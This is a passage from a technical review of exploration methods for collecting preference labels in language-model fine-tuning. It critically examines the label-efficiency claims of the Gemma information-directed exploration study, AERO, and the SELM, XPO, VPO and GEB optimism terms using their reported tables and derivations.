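A later experiment shows why the 2024 ranking may not carry over to policy training. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) gathered candidate responses from 30 open-weight models and had a language model label the selected pairs. They used each set of labels to train a new reward model and, separately, an 8-billion-parameter policy with DPO. The table gives the gains over the starting model in percentage points. RewardBench 2 tests reward models, and the DPO column averages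 four benchmarks covering mathematics, instruction following, factual knowledge and chat.

| Selection rule | Reward model, RewardBench 2 | Policy after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Random pair | +27.8 | +4.6 |
| Infomax | +29.7 | +1.6 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +22.4 | +2.3 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | +31.2 | +12.7 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 2 points for reward models and 0.8 points for policies as noise. By that standard, double Thompson sampling was worse than random selection on both measures, while infomax matched random selection for reward models and was worse for DPO. They found that double Thompson sampling often pairs two strong answers, which gives DPO little difference to learn from. Their reversed version pairs the response one ensemble member ranks first with the response another ranks last, and this change alone raised the score after DPO by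 more than 10 points. Double Thompson sampling also did much better with two alternatives to the DPO loss, but only on large datasets.

The two experiments used the reward model for different tasks. Dwaracherla and colleagues needed it to find the best of many responses from one model, and labels on the leading candidates suit that task well. RewardBench 2 covers a wider range of responses, and DPO learns from the contrast within each pair. The 2024 result is therefore fairly good evidence for developers who keep a model fixed and use a reward model to choose among its samples, but developers who train the policy itself have much less reason to expect a tenfold saving.

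## Information-directed exploration on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma (2026)

The 2024 experiment kept the language model fixed, so it could not show whether exploration saves labels when the model is learning too. Asghari and colleagues, including three of the four researchers from that study, tested this in March 2026 on a version of Gemma with about nine billion parameters. Their exploration method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. They projected that the saving would grow to a thousandfold at a million labels.

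### Four arms

The arms shared about 200,000 training prompts and a simulator built on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The simulator supplied the labels and computed each arm's win rate against the fine-tuned starting policy.

| Arm | Policy that writes the responses | Pair sent for labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting policy throughout | No uncertainty rule |
| Periodic | Latest policy, replaced at intervals | No uncertainty rule |
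| Online | Current policy, updated after every 64 labels | Two of 16 responses, at random |
| Information-directed | Current policy, updated after every 64 labels | The two of 16 whose comparison is most uncertain |

Every arm fits a reward model to the labels and trains the policy on that model's scores, rather than using DPO. In the two arms that update continuously, one step works as follows.

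1. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts.
2. The arm picks two responses per prompt, and the simulator labels the 64 pairs.
3. The reward model trains on the new labels.
4. The policy trains on two pairs per prompt. One is the labelled pair, and the other consists of the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 responses under the updated reward model.
5. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 further prompts, which receive no labels. It trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses and on the second-highest and second-lowest.

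For every 64 labels, the policy therefore learns from 256 pairs, 192 of which pair the responses that the reward model scored highest and lowest. The training signal for all 256 comes from the reward model's scores. Both arms use this form of best-and-worst sampling, which makes the online arm a stronger baseline than its random choice of pairs to label suggests, because its policy still trains mostly on pairs with a wide score gap.

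The design also trains the policy mostly on pairs other than those that inform the reward model. In DPO with selected pairs, each pair is used for both purposes, and a selection rule that suits one may harm the other.

### The affirmative nudge

Continuous training of this kind tends to collapse. Asghari and colleagues describe this "tanking" of performance as common in reinforcement learning from human feedback, and they had to prevent it before online learning could show any gain. To do so, they added a small positive constant, the affirmative nudge, to every training signal.

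The policy update is a variant of REINFORCE, a standard method that makes a response more probable if its signal is positive and less probable if it is negative. In simplified form, the change in the policy's parameters is

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \sum_{(y,y')} \big[\,s(y,y') + \varepsilon\,\big]\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The signal from the reward model, $s(y,y')$, is positive if the model favours $y$ and negative if it favours $y'$. The nudge is $\varepsilon$, and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction of parameter change that makes $y$ more probable.

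Each pair enters the sum in both orders. If the two orders have opposite signals, $s$ and $-s$, their contributions add up to

$$s\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y')\big] + \varepsilon\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y')\big]$$

The first bracket widens the gap between the better response and the worse one, but both can still become less probable as long as the worse one falls faster. The lost probability then goes to responses outside the sample, which may be worse than both. The second bracket counteracts this by slightly raising the probability of both responses. With a signal of 0.30 and a nudge of 0.05 (invented numbers), the better response gets a weight of +0.35 and the worse one −0.25. This plausibly explains why the nudge helps, though collapse could have other causes.

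If $y$ is an ordinary sample from the current policy, the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is exactly zero, because the probabilities of all responses must sum to one. A constant multiplied by that term therefore cancels on average. But most of the training pairs here are extremes picked by score, and for those the term need not cancel, so a constant can matter.

The online and information-directed arms share this training procedure, so the nudge cannot explain the gap between them. It may explain part of their lead over offline training, because the researchers report that online learning was effective only with the nudge.

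### An ensemble of 100 reward functions

To measure uncertainty, Asghari and colleagues attached 100 pairs of small networks to the reward model. Each pair has a prior network with two hidden layers of 256 units and a differential network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units. All the networks start from random weights, and training on the labels updates only the differential networks.

The reward model also has a main output network, which gives its best single estimate and supplies the scores for training the policy. Ensemble member $z$ adds the outputs of its own prior and differential networks to that estimate.

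Because the priors never change, the members' scores differ where there are few labels, and this disagreement shrinks as labels accumulate. Suppose the main estimate for a response is 2, and the priors of two members add +1 and −1. If the labels cover responses of this kind well, the first differential network learns to output about −1 and the second about +1, so both members score the response at about 2. If no labels cover them, training doesn't teach the differential networks to cancel the priors, and the members may score the response at 3 and 1.

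The 2024 study got a similar effect by pulling each of its ten networks, whose input never changed, back towards its starting weights. In the 2026 study, the body of the reward model also learns, but only through the main estimate, because the researchers freeze it while they train the differential networks. All the estimated uncertainty therefore lies in the last layers, and they name deeper uncertainty modelling as a possible improvement. The extra networks add less than 5% to the parameter count.

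The selection rule, infomax, considers all 120 possible pairs of 16 responses and picks the one on which the 100 members' predictions vary most.

Asghari and colleagues illustrate the rule with a prompt that asks whether a passage about drinking water is positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing, so a label could add almost no information. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral.", where a label identifies the right answer. In a second example, about a 1933 order on gold hoarding, the low-variance pair was two nearly identical sentences, while the high-variance pair gave the same answer with different reasoning.

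The researchers made these examples with the ensemble's initial weights, before it was trained on any labels. At that stage, the members disagree because random networks treat dissimilar inputs differently, so the variance mostly measures how differently the reward model represents two responses. Some of the benefit, especially early on, may therefore come from not wasting labels on near-duplicates. None of the four arms picks the two most dissimilar responses without using an ensemble, a comparison that would have shown how much the uncertainty estimates add.

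### How much of the tenfold saving is exploration

The tenfold saving over the offline arm includes the benefits of on-policy responses, the nudge and the steady supply of unlabelled training pairs.

Comparing the online and information-directed arms isolates the effect of the choice of pairs. Asghari and colleagues plot both learning curves but do not quantify the difference between them, either in win rate or in labels. They report that all the alternatives did much better than offline training and that information-directed exploration stood out. The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter review of the work, likewise concludes that periodic and online training helped but did not close the gap.

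Label-efficiency gains at the same win rate multiply, so dividing the tenfold saving between on-policy training and exploration requires knowing how many labels the online arm needed, which the paper doesn't report. If the online arm needed 100,000 labels to match the exploring arm at 20,000, on-policy training would account for a factor of 2 and exploration for a factor of 5. If it needed 40,000, the factors would be 5 and 2. Exploration's factor must be smaller than the full saving because online training beat offline training.

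These arms differ in two ways besides the labels. First, the exploring arm has a larger output network, with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, while the other arms have a single linear layer. The larger network did not improve the other arms, although it might still matter when combined with better labels.

A second confound is that the labelled pairs also train the policy. They make up a quarter of its training pairs, and are high-variance in the exploring arm but random in the online arm. The responses in a high-variance pair tend to differ more in content, and the size of that difference can affect training regardless of the information gained from the label. The other three quarters of the pairs are chosen by the same rule in both arms, so this influence is probably minor. Withholding the labelled pairs from policy training in both arms would have removed it.

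To show what better training looks like, the researchers print two models' answers to a multiple-choice problem about a man who would have covered 20 km more by walking at 14 km/h instead of 10. The offline model sets up the right equations but makes an algebra mistake and concludes that none of the options fits. The exploring model divides 20 km by the 4 km/h difference, gets five hours and correctly answers 50 km. The researchers describe their examples as simple and extreme, so the examples don't show how often the exploring model is better. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of exploration, because the weaker answer comes from the offline model.

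The experiment is good evidence that the whole system saves many labels under this simulator. It is moderately good evidence that the variance rule beats random selection, because the two arms are otherwise similar. It does not support the claim that exploration alone gives a tenfold saving in labels.

### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues expect their method with 1 million labels to match offline training with 1 billion. They did not train on anything like a billion labels. They fitted a curve to the results of each of the two methods and extended both curves:

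$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

The constant $a$ is the number of labels at which the fitted win rate is 50%, and $b$ sets how quickly the remaining losses shrink. To find how many offline labels match $n$ labels for the exploring arm, which is also the online method here, set the two win rates equal. The ones and the factors of 0.5 cancel, leaving

$$\left(\frac{n_{\text{off}}}{a_{\text{off}}}\right)^{-b_{\text{off}}} = \left(\frac{n}{a_{\text{on}}}\right)^{-b_{\text{on}}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n_{\text{off}} = a_{\text{off}}\left(\frac{n}{a_{\text{on}}}\right)^{b_{\text{on}}/b_{\text{off}}}$$

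The label-efficiency gain is $G(n) = n_{\text{off}}/n$. It is proportional to $n^{\rho-1}$, where $\rho = b_{\text{on}}/b_{\text{off}}$, and dividing its values at two label counts removes both $a$ constants. A rise from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at 1 million therefore requires

$$\frac{1{,}000}{10} = \left(\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{20{,}000}\right)^{\rho-1} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \rho = 1 + \frac{\ln 100}{\ln 50} \approx 2.2$$

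So the projection assumes that the exploring arm's exponent is about 2.2 times the offline arm's, and that this ratio holds far beyond the data. For the offline arm, a billion labels is 5,000 times the 200,000 in the headline result. The projection is very sensitive to the ratio, as the next table shows. Each row assumes a gain of 10 at 20,000 labels.

| Ratio of exponents, $\rho$ | Projected gain at 1 million labels |
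|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 71 |
| 2.0 | 500 |
| 2.18 | 1,000 |
| 2.5 | 3,500 |

The projected gain would be about 430 if the true ratio were 10% lower than 2.18, and about 2,300 if it were 10% higher. An error of that size is plausible because the ratio comes from two exponents, each fitted to a noisy curve over a limited range.

A thousandfold gain in labels also need not mean a large difference in quality. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that both arms had a win rate of 80% at the matching point and that $b$ was 0.1 for the offline arm and 0.218 for the exploring one. With a million labels each, the exploring arm would then reach 91.5% and the offline arm 83%, a gap of 8.5 points. The multiple is so large because the offline curve has become nearly flat.

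Another weakness is that the form of the curve assumes both methods approach a 100% win rate, whatever their exponents. The win rate is an average of the simulator's preference probabilities, and on some prompts no answer can win much more than half the time. If the right reply is the single word "positive" and the starting policy already gives it, a trained model can at best tie. If one prompt in ten were like this, even a perfect model's win rate could not exceed 95%. This ceiling would affect the exploring arm first, because its win rate is higher. Offline training could also have a lower ceiling of its own, since its labels cover only responses from the starting policy, and so it might never match the exploring arm.

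The extrapolation covers only the exploring and offline arms. If the online arm has the same exponent as the exploring arm, exploration saves the same fraction of labels at every scale, and all the growth in the projected gain comes from on-policy training. If the online arm's exponent is smaller, the advantage of exploration grows with the number of labels. A fit to the online curve would distinguish these cases, but none has been published. For now, the thousandfold figure is a fragile forecast of the gain from abandoning offline training. The Weekly Salt also distinguishes this forecast from the measured result, and doubts that it would hold with real annotators, other prompts or stronger base models.

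### Why infomax may work here after losing in 2024

Infomax performed worse than double Thompson sampling in 2024, and Dwaracherla and colleagues suspected this was because it used labels on poor responses. Asghari and colleagues did not test why infomax did better in 2026, so what follows is interpretation.

The most likely reason is that the policy changes during training. In 2024, the candidates always came from the same Gemini Nano, so every pool of 100 contained poor responses for infomax to select. In 2026, training makes such responses rarer, so the most uncertain pair among 16 responses from the current policy increasingly consists of answers the policy might really give. The policy's improvement therefore partly achieves what double Thompson sampling does by concentrating on likely winners.

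The reward model is also used differently. In 2024 it only had to pick the best of 100 responses, so misranking two bad ones had no effect. In 2026 it is used to train the policy on low-scoring responses as well as high-scoring ones. If it wrongly ranks a decent answer at the bottom, the policy learns to avoid that answer. Labels that improve the lower part of the ranking are therefore more useful than they were in 2024.

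Training the deeper layers of the reward model may also help, since labels in the 2024 experiments could not change how the model represented text. Dwaracherla and colleagues expected that training these layers would improve performance, but left open how to explore during that training. When these layers learn, a label on two weak answers can improve features that also help distinguish between strong ones.

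The last difference is the noise in the variance estimates, which may have reduced infomax's performance in 2024. For roughly normal values, a variance computed from ten networks has a relative error of about 47%, compared with 14% for one computed from 100 networks. The 2024 rule also took the maximum over 4,950 pairs, compared with 120 in 2026. The size of any effect on performance is unknown.

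These explanations are compatible with infomax's poor result in the DPO experiments by Melikidze and colleagues, where fixed models generated the candidates and the policy trained directly on the selected pairs.

The 2026 experiment did not test double Thompson sampling, so it shows that infomax can beat random selection in a system of this kind, but not that infomax is now better than double Thompson sampling. Running both rules with everything else unchanged would show whether the changing policy reverses the 2024 ranking.

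### Replication and related evidence

No independent team appears to have published a replication. Asghari and colleagues state that their paper does not give enough detail to reproduce the results, and the simulator is built on a proprietary model. Other researchers can therefore test the general idea but cannot check the tenfold figure.

The closest later test is in *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026), which cites the Gemma work but doesn't compare against it. Its method uses disagreement among reward models to decide which prompts to send to a labeller, a step that Asghari and colleagues had listed as future work. The policy writes 20 responses to each prompt, and each reward model in an ensemble picks the response it scores highest. If the picks are widely split, the method sends a pair of responses to the labeller, which is a reward model standing in for a human. If the picks mostly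 agree, the ensemble itself labels the pair whose outcome it is most confident about. The policy trains on both kinds of label, while the ensemble trains only on the labeller's.

The baseline runs DPO on pairs of ordinary samples from the current policy, so on-policy sampling cannot explain the difference. The table shows length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores at the end of training, with the number of labels collected in brackets.

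| Model | Before training | Passive online DPO | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 8.1 | 8.8 (64,000) | 11.7 (27,300) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 10.1 | 12.9 (64,000) | 15.3 (31,500) |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 29.7 | 40.5 (38,400) | 44.4 (18,300) |

On all three models, AERO scored higher on AlpacaEval than the passive baseline with fewer than half the labels, and AlpacaEval's judge was not used in training. On the 8-billion-parameter model, AERO reached 40.6 with 6,600 labels, about a sixth of the number the passive baseline needed to reach 40.5. That ratio is imprecise because it comes from a single training run and the passive baseline's curve was quite flat by then. On the smallest model, the passive baseline scored 10.2 at an earlier checkpoint and then dropped, so the final gap is wider than it was for most of the run.

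These gains also combine the effects of several changes. AERO chooses from 20 responses instead of two, picks its pairs by a rule, and adds labels from its own ensemble. Singhal and colleagues tested how AERO chooses which prompts to send to the labeller by sending the same share at random on the 1-billion-parameter model. Over three runs, the random version had a lower average win rate at every label budget the two versions shared. So disagreement does seem to identify prompts where a label is more useful, at least on a small model and with the labelling reward model as judge. No arm chose random pairs while keeping everything else the same, so this experiment does not isolate the effect of pair selection.

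Labels from that reward model are also free of noise, whereas human raters often disagree. Singhal and colleagues name this as a limitation. Noise could hurt a selective method more than a passive one, because a selective method picks comparisons on which its ensemble's predictions differ, and people will disagree on some of those too. AERO has a filter meant to remove such pairs, which discards any that its ensemble predicts, on average, to be close to even. Removing the filter made only a small difference, but with noise-free labels there was little noise for it to screen out.

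Oh and colleagues tested a different selection method, Active Preference Learning, so their contrary result neither confirms nor refutes the findings on Gemma.

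## Optimism terms added to DPO: SELM, XPO and their successors

The Gemma and AERO experiments used ensembles of reward models to find informative comparisons. Methods with an optimism term change the training loss instead, and the developer then labels ordinary samples from the resulting policy.

Three research groups published almost the same optimism term in May 2024. Zhang and colleagues introduced Self-Exploring Language Models (SELM). *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) introduced XPO, and *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) introduced VPO. The SELM and XPO papers report leads of about two points over iterative DPO on AlpacaEval 2. Their results imply that the methods reduce the number of preference labels needed by well under a factor of two, and it's unclear whether exploration produced that saving.

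### Deriving the term

The derivation starts from the reward-fitting loss $\mathcal{L}_R$ and subtracts a bonus for reward functions under which a very good policy exists:

$$\min_r\; \mathcal{L}_R(r) - \alpha V(r), \qquad V(r) = \mathbb{E}_x \max_\pi \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \Big\}$$

$V(r)$ is the highest score a policy could get if $r$ were the true reward, after subtracting the usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the bonus.

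The derivation of DPO ties $r$ to the best policy under it, written $\pi_r$, and a normalising constant $Z_r(x)$:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z_r(x)$$

Substituting this into $V(r)$ cancels the first term against the KL penalty and leaves $V(r) = \mathbb{E}_x[\beta \log Z_r(x)]$.

The bonus still has a loophole, because adding five points to every response's reward raises $V$ by five without changing the fit to the labels. To close it, the reward needs a zero point. Cen and colleagues require the average reward under a fixed "calibration" policy to be zero, and Zhang and colleagues subtract the average reward of reference responses. If the reference policy sets the zero point, averaging the equation above over reference responses gives

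$$V(r) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Replacing $\pi_r$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, turns reward fitting into DPO. The $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ part does not depend on $\theta$ and drops out:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) + \alpha\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

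The added term lowers the log-probability of responses that the reference policy tends to write. It does not estimate how uncertain a response's reward is, so it pushes down a typical response equally whether the labels provide a lot of information about it or none.

A small example shows which reward functions the bonus favours. The reference policy gives one response to a prompt 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, $\beta$ is 1, and the pair has no preference label yet.

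| Assumed reward of the rare response, relative to the common one | Bonus $V$ | How often the best policy writes the rare response |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points higher | 0.29 | 45% |
| Equal | 0.00 | 10% |
| 2 points lower | 0.11 | 1.5% |

The bonus is largest under the optimistic assumption that the rare response is good. The policy would then write it nearly half the time, and labels would soon show whether it is good. But assuming that the rare response is bad also gives a larger bonus than assuming that the two responses are equally good. With this zero point, $V$ equals $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_r)$, so it grows as the policy departs from the reference in either direction, though it favours the optimistic one.

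### SELM against a tuned baseline

Zhang and colleagues took their prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of 61,000 preference pairs, and split it into three equal parts, one for each four-step round.

1. The latest policy writes one new response to each prompt.
2. PairRM, a small reward model with 0.4 billion parameters, ranks the new response alongside the two responses stored in the dataset.
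3. The best of the three becomes the winner of a training pair and the worst becomes the loser.
4. The policy trains on these pairs with DPO plus the optimism term, which lowers the log-probability of the new response. The trained model is also the reference for the next round.

Exploration has limited influence over the labels in this loop. Each pair contains at most one new response, and none if the new response ranks second of the three. If the new response were equally likely to take each rank, a third of the pairs would contain only stored responses. When the new response ranks first, DPO raises its probability while the optimism term lowers it.

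The baseline is iterative DPO with the same loop but no optimism term. The researchers tuned it by grid search over the number of rounds, batch size, learning rate and rule for updating the pairs. They kept those settings for SELM and chose $\alpha$ from four values by average reward on held-out prompts. The first three columns of numbers below are length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates. MT-Bench scores two-turn conversations out of ten, and the last column averages six academic benchmarks.

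| Model and method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | MT-Bench, round 3 | Academic average, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, iterative DPO | 20.53 | 22.12 | 22.19 | 7.46 | 58.4 |
| Zephyr-7B, SELM | 20.52 | 21.84 | 24.25 | 7.61 | 58.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, iterative DPO | 30.89 | 33.91 | 33.17 | 8.18 | 64.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, SELM | 31.09 | 33.53 | 34.67 | 8.25 | 65.0 |

SELM beat iterative DPO on every measure, by 2.1 and 1.5 points on AlpacaEval for the two starting models. The 16.2 and 11.8 points reported in the paper's introduction are improvements over the starting models themselves. Iterative DPO alone gained 14.2 and 10.3 points over the same models, or 87% of SELM's improvement in both cases.

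SELM led plain DPO on AlpacaEval only after the third round. After two rounds, it was slightly behind on both models. On Llama-3, plain DPO's score fell from 33.91 to 33.17 in the third round, so comparing each method's best checkpoint reduces SELM's lead from 1.5 points to 0.8. SELM also saved no labels on that model, because it needed a third round to pass the score that plain DPO reached in two.

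Zhang and colleagues also compared SELM head-to-head with iterative DPO trained on twice as much data, though only on Zephyr, and SELM won. This result suggests that SELM is more than twice as label-efficient, but that estimate is inflated because the baseline had almost stopped improving, gaining only 0.07 points in its third round.

They also varied the weight of the term on Zephyr. At $\alpha = 0.0001$, SELM behaved much like plain iterative DPO, and large values made it too optimistic to be effective. The Zephyr results in the table used 0.001, but the Llama-3 results used 0.0001, the value that made little difference on Zephyr. The term may act more strongly on Llama-3, but without a similar ablation there, the 1.5-point lead is weak evidence that the term has any effect.

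### XPO and the claim of a quarter of the data

XPO uses the same kind of term, but its theoretical version draws only one response in each pair from the current policy. The other comes from the reference policy, and the term lowers that response's log-probability.

Xie and colleagues justify deliberate exploration with a problem that has only two responses, with rewards of 1 and 0.5, and a reference policy that almost never generates the better one. As long as online DPO samples the worse response twice in every round, its comparisons contain no information, and the policy can stay unchanged. They prove that this can last for $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds, which is about 260 rounds with $\beta = 0.02$ and about 134,000 with $\beta = 0.01$. In the second case, the better response has a probability of roughly 1 in 268,000, and the chance that it has not appeared after 134,000 rounds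 is about 37%.

The proof shows that passive collection can fail badly, but not that it usually does. In its example, the good response becomes rarer as $\beta$ gets smaller, whereas a real starting model may already write good responses fairly often. The example also makes the remedy look easier than it is, because with only two responses, any probability taken from one goes to the other. A language model has an enormous number of possible responses, so probability taken from typical ones may go to poor ones.

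For XPO itself, the paper proves that the number of rounds needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy grows in proportion to

$$\frac{C \log|\Pi|}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies and $C$, the coverability, measures how well a single fixed distribution of responses could cover everything those policies might write. Unlike the bound for online DPO, this one does not grow exponentially as $\beta$ shrinks, though it has a hidden factor that is exponential in the range of the rewards.

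The experiment differed from the method in this theorem. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers drew both responses from the current policy, although they warn in the main text that doing so can prevent adequate exploration when $\beta$ is small. They ran three rounds and set $\alpha$ to 0.00001, then 0.000005, then zero, so the final round was plain DPO. The guarantee therefore gives little reason to expect a gain from the version they ran, and evidence of one has to come from the benchmarks.

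Xie and colleagues used Dong and colleagues' pipeline, including its starting policy (an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model) and its 20,000 prompts per round. A preference model supplied the labels. The baseline was the same loop without the optimism term. They also scored Dong and colleagues' final model, which had trained on the best and worst of eight responses. GSM8K, in the last column, is a set of school mathematics problems.

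| Model | Responses per prompt | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | none | 9.08 | 9.4 | 73.46 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 2 | 23.27 | 19.2 | 77.79 |
| XPO, round 1 | 2 | 22.14 | 18.7 | 76.57 |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 2 | 23.68 | 20.1 | 72.10 |
| XPO, round 2 | 2 | 24.65 | 23.2 | 75.51 |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 2 | 27.33 | 24.9 | 72.93 |
| XPO, round 3 | 2 | 29.35 | 27.2 | 75.97 |
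| Dong and colleagues, final | 8 | 31.70 | 23.1 | 78.62 |

The paper concludes that XPO can match passive or heuristic exploration with significantly less preference data. Less data here means generating two responses per prompt instead of eight, not fewer training pairs, since all three final models trained on at most one pair per prompt. The difference would matter if people judged the responses, because eight responses require about ten comparisons and two require only one.

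But the iterative DPO baseline, which has no optimism term, also used two responses per prompt. It beat the eight-response model on Arena-Hard, 24.9 to 23.1, and trailed it on AlpacaEval by 4.4 points, while XPO trailed by 2.4. Most of the supposed saving therefore comes from using two responses instead of eight, which either method can do.

XPO itself added 2.0 points over that baseline on AlpacaEval and 2.3 on Arena-Hard. Assuming XPO improved steadily during its third round, the results by round suggest that it matched the baseline's final AlpacaEval score after about 51,000 prompts and its final Arena-Hard score after about 49,000, whereas the baseline used 60,000. By this rough estimate, the baseline needed about 1.2 times as many labels as XPO to reach the same score on each benchmark.

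Even this estimate is uncertain. Xie and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary and caution that changing the training seed can shift the chat win rates by 3 to 4 points, more than either lead. Over all nine academic benchmarks, XPO and iterative DPO had nearly the same average scores, 59.6 and 59.5. XPO scored 3 points higher on GSM8K, where iterative DPO ended slightly below the starting policy, but iterative DPO scored higher on all four of the reasoning benchmarks in the appendix.

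### VPO and its reversible sign

Cen and colleagues give the optimism term an adjustable sign. The plus sign, used in the derivation above, pushes the policy away from the calibration policy, which suits online collection because new labels can correct a wrong guess. The minus sign pulls the policy back towards it, which suits offline training because no new labels will arrive to correct an overrated response.

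The VPO paper's clearest evidence for the online version comes from small simulations. In one, an algorithm repeatedly chose among ten options with hidden rewards. Over 50 runs, VPO with a suitable $\alpha$ lost slightly more reward than a purely passive method in the first 100 steps and less in the long run. Exploration should produce this pattern, because early tests sacrifice some reward but lead to better choices later. However, ten options are few enough to try them all, so the result is weak evidence about exploring a language model's responses. The paper also reports gains from VPO on text summarisation.

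*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) directly compares a new term with all three earlier ones, training larger models with the earlier terms as baselines.

### Do the earlier bonuses favour familiar responses?

Li and colleagues argue that the theory behind the earlier bonuses fails to produce exploration, and that these bonuses favour responses that are already likely under the reference policy. They count a bonus as optimistic if it raises a response's probability more strongly, or lowers it less strongly, the more rarely past policies have produced that response. In practice they use the reference policy in place of past policies.

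They apply the test to the bonus $V(r)$ without a zero point. Substituting DPO's implicit reward, $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, makes the normalising constant $Z_r$ equal to 1 for every policy, so $V$ is always zero and has no effect. They then replace the usual KL penalty with other measures of distance between policies. For two of these, forward KL and the Hellinger distance, the bonus becomes an average over reference responses that grows as the policy gives those responses more probability, so training pulls the policy back towards the reference.

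Their intuition is that the two halves of the objective work against exploration. The penalty keeps the maximising policy near the reference, and the reward fitting then raises rewards where that policy has high probability, so rewards rise mainly for familiar responses.

The algebra is sound, but it does not apply to the losses that SELM, XPO and VPO minimise. These methods use the ordinary KL penalty, for which the bonus without a zero point has no effect. The stronger criticism, that the bonus favours familiar responses, therefore holds only for the other distances. SELM and VPO also fix a zero point, which is why the term $-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\log \pi_\theta]$ remains. Its derivative with respect to a response's probability is $-\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$, so it pushes down harder on responses that the reference model generates more often, as the test requires.

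Li and colleagues largely concede this, describing the earlier implementations as approximations and adaptations that work in practice. They also show that all three are special cases of their own framework. Their remaining criticism is that the earlier derivations don't extend to other distance measures. Their test also treats rare responses as exploration, but a rare response can be nonsense just as easily as an untried good idea.

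Their General Exploratory Bonus (GEB) replaces $-\log \pi_\theta$ with other functions that fall as the policy's probability rises. They tried $-\pi_\theta$, $1/\pi_\theta$ and $\operatorname{arctanh}(1-\pi_\theta)$, and applied them only to losing responses so that winners would not become less likely. They trained each method for three rounds on UltraFeedback prompts, using preferences from an 8-billion-parameter reward model. The table gives win rates over the starting model on held-out prompts for the runs with the ordinary KL penalty.

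| Method | Mistral-Instruct-v0.3 | Llama-3-8B-SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 78.42 | 73.11 |
| SELM | 77.56 | 74.19 |
| XPO | 79.71 | 72.40 |
| VPO | 78.57 | 71.61 |
| GEB, $-\pi$ | 81.00 | 74.34 |
| GEB, $1/\pi$ | 80.00 | 74.76 |
| GEB, arctanh | 79.71 | 74.98 |

Of the three earlier methods, SELM scored below iterative DPO on Mistral and above it on Llama-3, while XPO and VPO showed the opposite pattern. The differences, between −1.5 and +1.3 points, look like variation around zero, which weakens the case that the original two-point leads came from the optimism term.

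On held-out prompts, all three GEB variants beat iterative DPO on both models, by 1.2 to 2.6 points. The margin over the best earlier method was at most 1.3 points, and the best variant on each model was the worst of the three on the other. On AlpacaEval with Llama-3, the three variants scored 28.3, 26.1 and 24.9, compared with 25.7 for iterative DPO. The variant that scored 24.9 was the one that did best on held-out prompts for this model. With three variants to choose from, the best score on any single benchmark will tend to overstate the gain.

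The largest gains were in mathematics. Li and colleagues started with 17,000 problems and removed the about 5,000 that Qwen2.5-7B could solve within two attempts. They trained on the other 12,000, which the model rarely answers correctly, and checked answers with a program. They measured how often the trained model solved a problem at least once in 16 attempts.

| Method | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | AIME 2025 | Average |
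|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 89.8 | 57.8 | 23.2 | 56.9 |
| GEB, $-\pi$ | 92.8 | 64.6 | 28.2 | 61.9 |
| GEB, $1/\pi$ | 93.0 | 65.8 | 29.5 | 62.8 |
| GEB, arctanh | 92.8 | 64.6 | 29.4 | 62.3 |

All three variants lead by 5 to 6 points, which is more convincing than any result in the chat experiments. The lead appears where the theory predicts, on problems whose good answers the model rarely samples. The measure somewhat favours the method, because a policy that varies its answers more is more likely to succeed at least once in 16 attempts. The comparison also omits SELM, XPO and VPO, so it does not show that GEB's particular functions are needed.

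### Exploration or regularisation?

An optimism term could raise a win rate in two ways. It could encourage exploration, leading the policy to write less typical responses and learn more from their labels. Or it could act as a regulariser, improving what the policy learns from whatever pairs it has. Regularisation might still be useful, but its benefit would not depend on collecting different labels.

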